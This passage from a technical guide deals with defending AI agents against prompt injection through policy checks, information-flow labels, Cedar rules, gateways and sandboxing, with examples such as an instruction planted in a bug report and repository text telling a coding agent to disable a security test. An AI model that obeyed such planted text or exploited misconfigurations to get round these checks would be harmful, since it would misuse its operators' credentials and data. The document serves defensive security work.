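The AgentDojo figures cover all four models. The Toolathlon figures cover one model on all 108 tasks, where Sapien made the average task 24% longer. Some tasks failed because the policy was too literal, such as when it required "London Luxury Hotel" but the database had "London Luxury".

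The shop could avoid most of the delay by having a developer write the policy once, because its complaints agent does the same job every day. The long delays come from writing a policy for each new request, which a general-purpose assistant needs. Sapien's ordinary checks take less than a millisecond.

Over 80% of the attacks that got past Sapien depended on the meaning of text, such as a false statement in an email the agent was allowed to send. Sapien can use a language model to check whether an email faithfully summarises a document, but an attacker may be able to manipulate that model as well. Tiffany and colleagues assume that nothing can bypass Sapien's checks. That assumption fails if hostile code runs in the same process as the checks, so a stateful policy doesn't replace isolation.

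### Tracking where data came from

Sapien's policies depend on a person or model working out the right sequence in advance. Information-flow control instead labels each piece of data with its origin and who may read it, then carries those labels through everything the agent does. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an information-flow control system for agents.

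Each label has two parts. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. The confidentiality part can be a set of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Cem may read one document, and Ben, Cem and Dina may read another, only Ben and Cem may read a text that draws on both. By default, a model's output inherits the labels of everything in the model's input, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input influenced the output.

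Before each tool call, FIDES can enforce two rules:

1. A call with serious consequences may go ahead only if its tool and arguments are all trusted.
2. Data that only the people in set S may read can go to a channel with readers R only if R ⊆ S, meaning that everybody on the channel may read the data.

The second rule stops the Slack leak, because a public channel has readers who aren't allowed to see the customer list. It also covers the summary of the personnel document, since the summary inherits the document's label.

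Applied strictly, the first rule would stop legitimate refunds as well as the wrong one. Every complaint comes from a customer and is therefore untrusted, so a model that has read one could never pay a refund. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable that the main model can refer to but not read. A separate model without tools reads the email and answers a fixed question, such as whether the customer reports a broken item, with only "yes" or "no". The policy can accept that answer because it carries one bit of untrusted information. If the order number comes from the shop's database, a planted instruction can change the answer but can't redirect the money.

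Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for the company's Agent Framework in May. In the post's example, an attacker plants an instruction in a bug report to make an agent read a file of secrets and post it as a public comment. The agent can read the file, but the file's contents carry the label "private", so the framework blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

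Developers can also make mistakes with labels. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the Agent Framework treats the tool's data as trusted and public, which is as unsafe a default as an engine that allows everything when it has no rules. Labels can also be too restrictive, because one untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it, and the policy may then refuse later tool calls. Hiding untrusted text from the main model avoids some of these refusals, but Microsoft notes that this requires a second model call and leaves the agent working from summaries.

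Information-flow rules can also increase running time, as the test by Palumbo and colleagues showed, and they can block useful work. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examined how the arrangement of agents and tools affects how much useful work is lost. Better arrangements reduced the loss, but only up to a point. To recover more, developers need safe ways to relax a label, such as the one-bit answer.

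FIDES also allows a small leak, because it tracks data that the agent copies or summarises but not what somebody could infer from the agent's choices. If the agent emails a supplier only when a customer's account is overdue, the supplier can infer from receiving the email that the account is overdue, whatever the email contains. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean blocking almost every outgoing call once the agent had read anything confidential.

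## Deciding when policy code needs isolation

Isolation would not have stopped the refund on order 4472, and it takes work to build and run. Before adding it, developers need to know who could interfere with the policy code, what that person would gain and how much the company could lose. The answers differ greatly between a ten-line function the shop wrote and a program a stranger uploaded.

### Six questions to ask in order

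The procedure starts with the simplest arrangement, policy code inside the host application with a mutation check and a snapshot. Each answer either keeps that arrangement unchanged or adds to it.

1. **Who wrote the policy code, and who can change it?** If anyone outside the company can, the application needs protection from the code. The company should replace the code with data if possible, and otherwise run it in a confined worker. The publisher of a package that updates itself counts as somebody who can change it.
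2. **What other code shares its process?** This means every installed package and plugin, including those that a framework brings with it. Very few companies have read them all.
3. **Can the agent run code or install plugins in that process?** If so, a misled model can do anything a hostile package can. Either the tool that runs code has to move out, or the policy check and the credentials do.
4. **Which credentials does the process hold?** Hostile code can use them directly, so what matters is how much the payment key permits, even if the tools allow less. A valuable key belongs in a gateway, together with the policy check.
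5. **How harmful is the worst call, and can anyone undo it?** If the damage would be small and reversible, the company can reasonably accept the risk from packages it hasn't read.
6. **Does the company trust whoever operates the machine?** If not, it needs protected memory with attestation, or a different machine.

A company may need several of these protections at once. For example, a service that runs its customers' rules might use a gateway to protect its keys from the agent's packages, and a confined worker to protect the gateway from those rules.

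The worst call is often hard to identify. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, suggests looking for an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing it can finish before it needs an independent decision. For the shop's agent, that might be 500.00 in refunds in a day, if an employee has to approve anything beyond that. The guide also points out that nobody can reliably undo a disclosure, so an agent that only reads data isn't automatically low-risk.

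A rough calculation can help decide whether the credentials justify a gateway. Suppose the shop puts the chance of a hostile package at 1 in 1,000 per year. If the payment company caps the key at 2000.00 of refunds a day and the shop would notice the theft within two days, the most it can lose is 4000.00. The expected loss is then 4.00 a year, which is less than a gateway costs to run. The 1 in 1,000 is a guess, but even at 1 in 100 the expected loss is only 40.00 a year. If the same key can transfer the shop's whole balance of 500,000.00 to any account, the expected loss at 1 in 1,000 is 500.00 a year, and a single theft could close the business. Asking the payment company for a more limited key may be the cheapest protection available.

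### Rules as data instead of code

Policy code is a program that the computer runs. Policy data is something that a program reads, such as a spending limit or a list of approved tools. A company that hosts agents for many shops may not need to run their programs at all if each shop can fill in a form like this:

```json
{"max_refund_cents": 5000, "ask_above_cents": 3000, "max_days_since_order": 90}
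```

The company's own code reads the three numbers, rejects any field it doesn't recognise and applies the limits. A shop can choose a bad number, but it can't read another shop's key, because the company doesn't run anything the shop submits. The company can also cap the shop's limits at its own.

Loading a data file can run code if the loader allows it. For example, some loaders for YAML, a common format for configuration files, can create arbitrary Python objects, which can run code in the process. The company also has to control who can edit the numbers, since changing 5000 to 500000 does as much harm as changing the code that reads it.

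A form covers only the rules its designers thought of. If a shop wants a higher limit for customers with more than ten past orders, the company has to add a field. A restricted language such as Cedar, which AWS uses for its gateway policies, gives customers more freedom without letting them write ordinary programs. In Cedar, the shop's limit might read:

```text
permit (principal, action == Action::"RefundOrder", resource)
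when { context.amount_cents > 0 && context.amount_cents <= 5000 };
```

A Cedar rule is a condition on who is acting, the action, its target, and any other facts the host supplies. The language has no loops or user-defined functions, so every evaluation ends. A rule also can't open a file, contact a server, read the clock, change a tool call's arguments, or remember anything between calls.

Cedar can still express quite complicated policies. In an example from *Secure Agents*, an HR agent may cancel a contract only if six conditions hold, covering matching organisations, an authenticated user, the user's role, the contract's status, business hours and a separate approval for large contracts. The policy takes three rules, and Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits.

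Cedar doesn't prevent bad rules, though. `permit (principal, action, resource);` is a valid policy that allows everything. Software can detect a rule like that before anyone loads it, but a shared service also has to avoid some less obvious mistakes:

- **Loading every customer's rules together.** One shop's `permit` could then authorise another shop's refunds, and one hostile `forbid` could block everybody's. The host should load only the rules of the shop whose call it is checking.
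- **Ignoring evaluation errors.** Cedar skips a rule that fails during evaluation, so a `forbid` that reads a missing fact blocks nothing. Checking the rules against a schema before loading them catches most such cases.
- **Showing customers' rule names to the model.** *Secure Agents* returns the name of the matching rule as the reason for a denial. That is helpful when the company wrote the rules, but a hostile customer could put an instruction in the name.

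Rules written in a restricted language still depend on some ordinary code. In *Secure Agents*, about thirty lines of TypeScript look up the contract, collect the facts about the user and pass them to Cedar. A mistake in that code can give a correct rule false facts. The restricted language limits what a rule's author can do to the application, but because the Cedar engine runs in the agent's process, other code in the application can still interfere with the rule.

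### Five cases

The table applies the questions to five common situations. "Structured tools" are tools that take fixed arguments, such as an order number and an amount, and can't run code.

| Case | Party to guard against | Weakest adequate arrangement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own reviewed function, with structured tools only | A mistaken developer or a misled model | In-process check with a snapshot, and a capped key | A hostile package |
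| A third-party policy plugin | The plugin's publisher, or somebody who takes over its releases | Confined worker, with the company's own limit applied afterwards | Wrong verdicts within that limit |
| Policy code uploaded by customers of a shared service | A customer attacking the service or another customer | Rules as data, or a fresh confined worker for each call if customers need code | Bad rules, and bugs in the evaluator or the kernel |
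| A coding agent with a shell in the host process | A misled model that can run commands | Agent and shell in a sandbox, with the policy check and credentials outside | Damage to files the agent may edit, and harmful changes that a reviewer misses |
| A regulated service on a cloud whose operator the company doesn't trust | The operator | Gateway in attested, protected memory, or on the company's own machine | Attacks on the hardware, outages and false records |

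The shop can keep its own refund-limit function in the host application because the model can fill in only an order number and an amount. The shop should revisit the questions whenever its tools, packages or credentials change, since a more powerful key or a tool that runs Python could change the answer.

Suppose the shop buys a third-party policy plugin that estimates whether a refund is fraudulent. The plugin needs the proposed call and some order history but not the payment key, so it can run in a confined worker. If the plugin has to contact its vendor's server, the worker needs network access to that address only, and the shop should assume that everything it gives the plugin will reach the vendor. Some frameworks can load plugins only into their own process. In that case, the shop can write a small hook that forwards each call to the plugin in the worker, or it can review the plugin,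 pin its version and trust it as it does its own code.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which Australia's cyber security centre wrote with agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes how this can go wrong. An organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to its customer-support agent and gives it broad access at start-up, and an attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on authorisation decisions it stored earlier, and the attacker moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Confining the component would have removed most of its access. The organisation also needed to check permissions at every call, because a policy check in a separate process can return an outdated "allow" just as easily.

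**Customers' policy code.** Rules written as data are the better choice here because the company then has no hostile program to contain. If customers need to write code, the service should isolate each customer's code from other customers' code and from the service itself. OpenClaw similarly advises people who share its agent program to run separate gateways under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines if they need isolation between hostile users. It describes its approval prompts as guardrails for the operator's intentions.

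**A coding agent with a shell.** The policy hook can still catch mistakes, but the enforcement has to be somewhere the shell can't reach. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and text in the repository tells the agent to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. Repository rules block the unsafe changes, and the agent's credentials let it propose a fix but not merge it. The agent may waste time or propose a harmful change, but a reviewer has to approve the change before it reaches production.

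OpenAI also warns that an agent harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, doesn't inherently isolate anything. Developers therefore have to check the default settings. OpenClaw, for example, leaves sandboxing off by default and runs shell commands on the gateway's machine without requiring approval, because it is meant to be a personal assistant for one trusted operator.

**A regulated service.** A clinic might use an agent to read patients' records and order tests. A gateway is a small program, so the clinic may find it easier to run one on its own machine than to set up attestation. That protects the decision to order a test, but the host application still holds the records in memory on the cloud provider's server. If the regulator requires the clinic to keep the cloud provider's staff from reading the records, the host application also needs protected memory. The clinic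 also has to consider the model provider, which receives whatever the application puts in the prompt.

### OpenClaw's trusted tool policies

OpenClaw has a formal procedure for trusting third-party policy code. A plugin can register a "trusted tool policy", which runs before all ordinary hooks. OpenClaw's built-in policies run first, followed by those from installed plugins in the order the plugins load. According to OpenClaw, an installed plugin can use this tier only if the operator has explicitly enabled it and the plugin has declared each policy's ID in advance. OpenClaw rejects undeclared IDs before registration and advises developers to reserve the tier for checks the host already trusts, such as budget limits.

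This gives the operator a list of the plugins that supply trusted policies, and it prevents a plugin from accidentally registering a policy it didn't declare. Running these policies early also prevents ordinary hooks from making decisions before them.

But none of this confines the plugin. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* states that plugins run in the same process as the Gateway, OpenClaw's central program, and tells operators to treat them as trusted code. Declaring an ID such as `refund-limit` doesn't restrict what the plugin's code does. A hostile plugin outside the trusted tier could still interfere with the trusted policies because it shares their memory. The check for undeclared IDs catches only plugins that use the official registration function.

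According to a March 2026 advisory listed in GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), a plugin's ability to run commands through OpenClaw falls within the trusted plugin boundary.

OpenClaw's sandbox doesn't change this, because it puts the agent's tools in containers but leaves the Gateway and its plugins on the host. Operators can instead run the whole Gateway in a container, which protects the rest of the machine but keeps the plugins and policies together inside that container.

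Operators therefore have to decide whether to trust a plugin when they install it. OpenClaw warns about code from new sources, but it has no built-in block on dangerous code during installation or updates. Operators can supply their own command to allow, block or warn about each install or update. OpenClaw also recommends pinning exact versions and inspecting the unpacked code before enabling it. An operator who isn't willing to take these steps for a policy plugin should run it outside the OpenClaw process.

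### What standards and official guidance require

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, applies to US federal systems, and many companies use it voluntarily. Its process isolation control, SC-39, is in all three baselines, the minimum sets of controls for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact, according to STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. SC-39 requires a separate execution domain for each process, such as its own address space. Ordinary operating systems already provide this, and the control doesn't limit how much code a company puts into one process. The shop could meet it with the refund limit and the receipt package in the same process.

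The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-39 Mappings* reproduces more of NIST's discussion, in which NIST mentions sandboxing and virtualisation as ways to limit what potentially untrusted software can reach. Limiting that reach is the reason for putting customers' policy code in a confined worker.

Security function isolation, SC-3, is more relevant to the refund limit. It requires organisations to separate security functions from everything else. For code outside the kernel, CSF Tools' *SC-3* mentions file-system protection for the code on disk and address-space protection for the code while it runs. A gateway with its own process and user account can have both protections from the agent, while a hook in the agent's process has no address-space protection from the other packages there. An optional addition to the control is to keep as few non-security functions as possible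 inside the boundary, which is a good reason not to import a receipt package into the gateway.

Only the high-impact general baseline includes SC-3, and none includes AC-25, the reference monitor control (CSF Tools). NIST therefore doesn't expect every system to isolate its security checks, which fits with asking about the worst tool call before deciding whether to isolate policy code.

NIST is still working out how the catalogue applies to agents. In its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST plans adapted sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents. (An executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".) The project has released a concept paper with a draft description of each set, and a more detailed outline for predictive AI. The NIST draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) proposes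 common terms for attacks and defences. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents. NIST is accepting comments on it until 18 December.

Other official advice focuses on how much access agents get. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice strictly would probably not run the clinic's agent at all.

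US agencies also published ten voluntary practices in October, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway and expecting agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". That is a strong reason not to rely on a hook that the agent's own shell can reach, even if nobody has planted instructions for the agent to follow.

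Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems* that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has moved "excessive agency" from sixth to third place in its 2026 list for language models. An agent with tools or permissions it doesn't need has this problem wherever its policy code runs, so removing them should come before isolating that code. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026), a guide released in November, covers access controls, runtime protection and the software supply chain. Open Security Architecture, which applies the NIST controls to agents' tools, recommends that tools enforce their own access rules instead of relying on the permissions an agent claims to have.

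### The case against isolating by default

A company could isolate all its policy code without answering the questions. This would protect it where a developer would have answered wrongly, such as by believing a key is harmless when it isn't. But isolation has drawbacks even when nobody attacks.

Delay is usually the smallest of them, since a model call takes far longer than a network round trip. But it can matter when no model is involved. If the shop tests a new rule by replaying 100,000 recorded calls one after another, round trips of 10 milliseconds add about 17 minutes. In-process checks that take 0.1 milliseconds each would take 10 seconds in total.

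Outages are more serious. If the host application and the gateway are each unavailable for 43 minutes a month, at different times, the shop can't pay refunds for about 86 minutes that month. Somebody also has to update the gateway, renew its certificates and respond when it fails at night. A two-person company may maintain the gateway so poorly that it becomes less secure than the application it was meant to protect.

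Isolation also makes debugging harder. When the check is in the host application, a developer can pause the program at the comparison with 50.00 and see the arguments, the limit and the verdict together. With a gateway, the developer has to match entries in two logs, and the two programs may be running different versions of the rules. A confined worker is even harder to debug because the host treats a crash as "deny", so a typo in the rules looks like a refusal. The worker's launcher can save error messages to a separate log for developers, as long as the model never sees them.

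Working on a gateway also leaves a small team less time for the rules, and a missing check on who owns an order will probably harm most shops more than a hostile package would. Microsoft acknowledges that its full governance toolkit may be "overkill" for simple uses, and offers a minimal setup that only loads and evaluates policies. AWS likewise puts argument validation and limited permissions for each agent at level two of its five maturity levels, and policy enforcement at a gateway at level four.

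The in-process check is therefore a sensible default for a company's own policy code and structured tools, if the credentials in the process can do only limited damage. If they can do more, the company should isolate the check and move the credentials out of the process at the same time.

Developers can make policy code easier to isolate by writing the policy function so that it takes plain data, returns a verdict and depends on nothing else in the application. The same function can then run in a hook now and in a gateway later.
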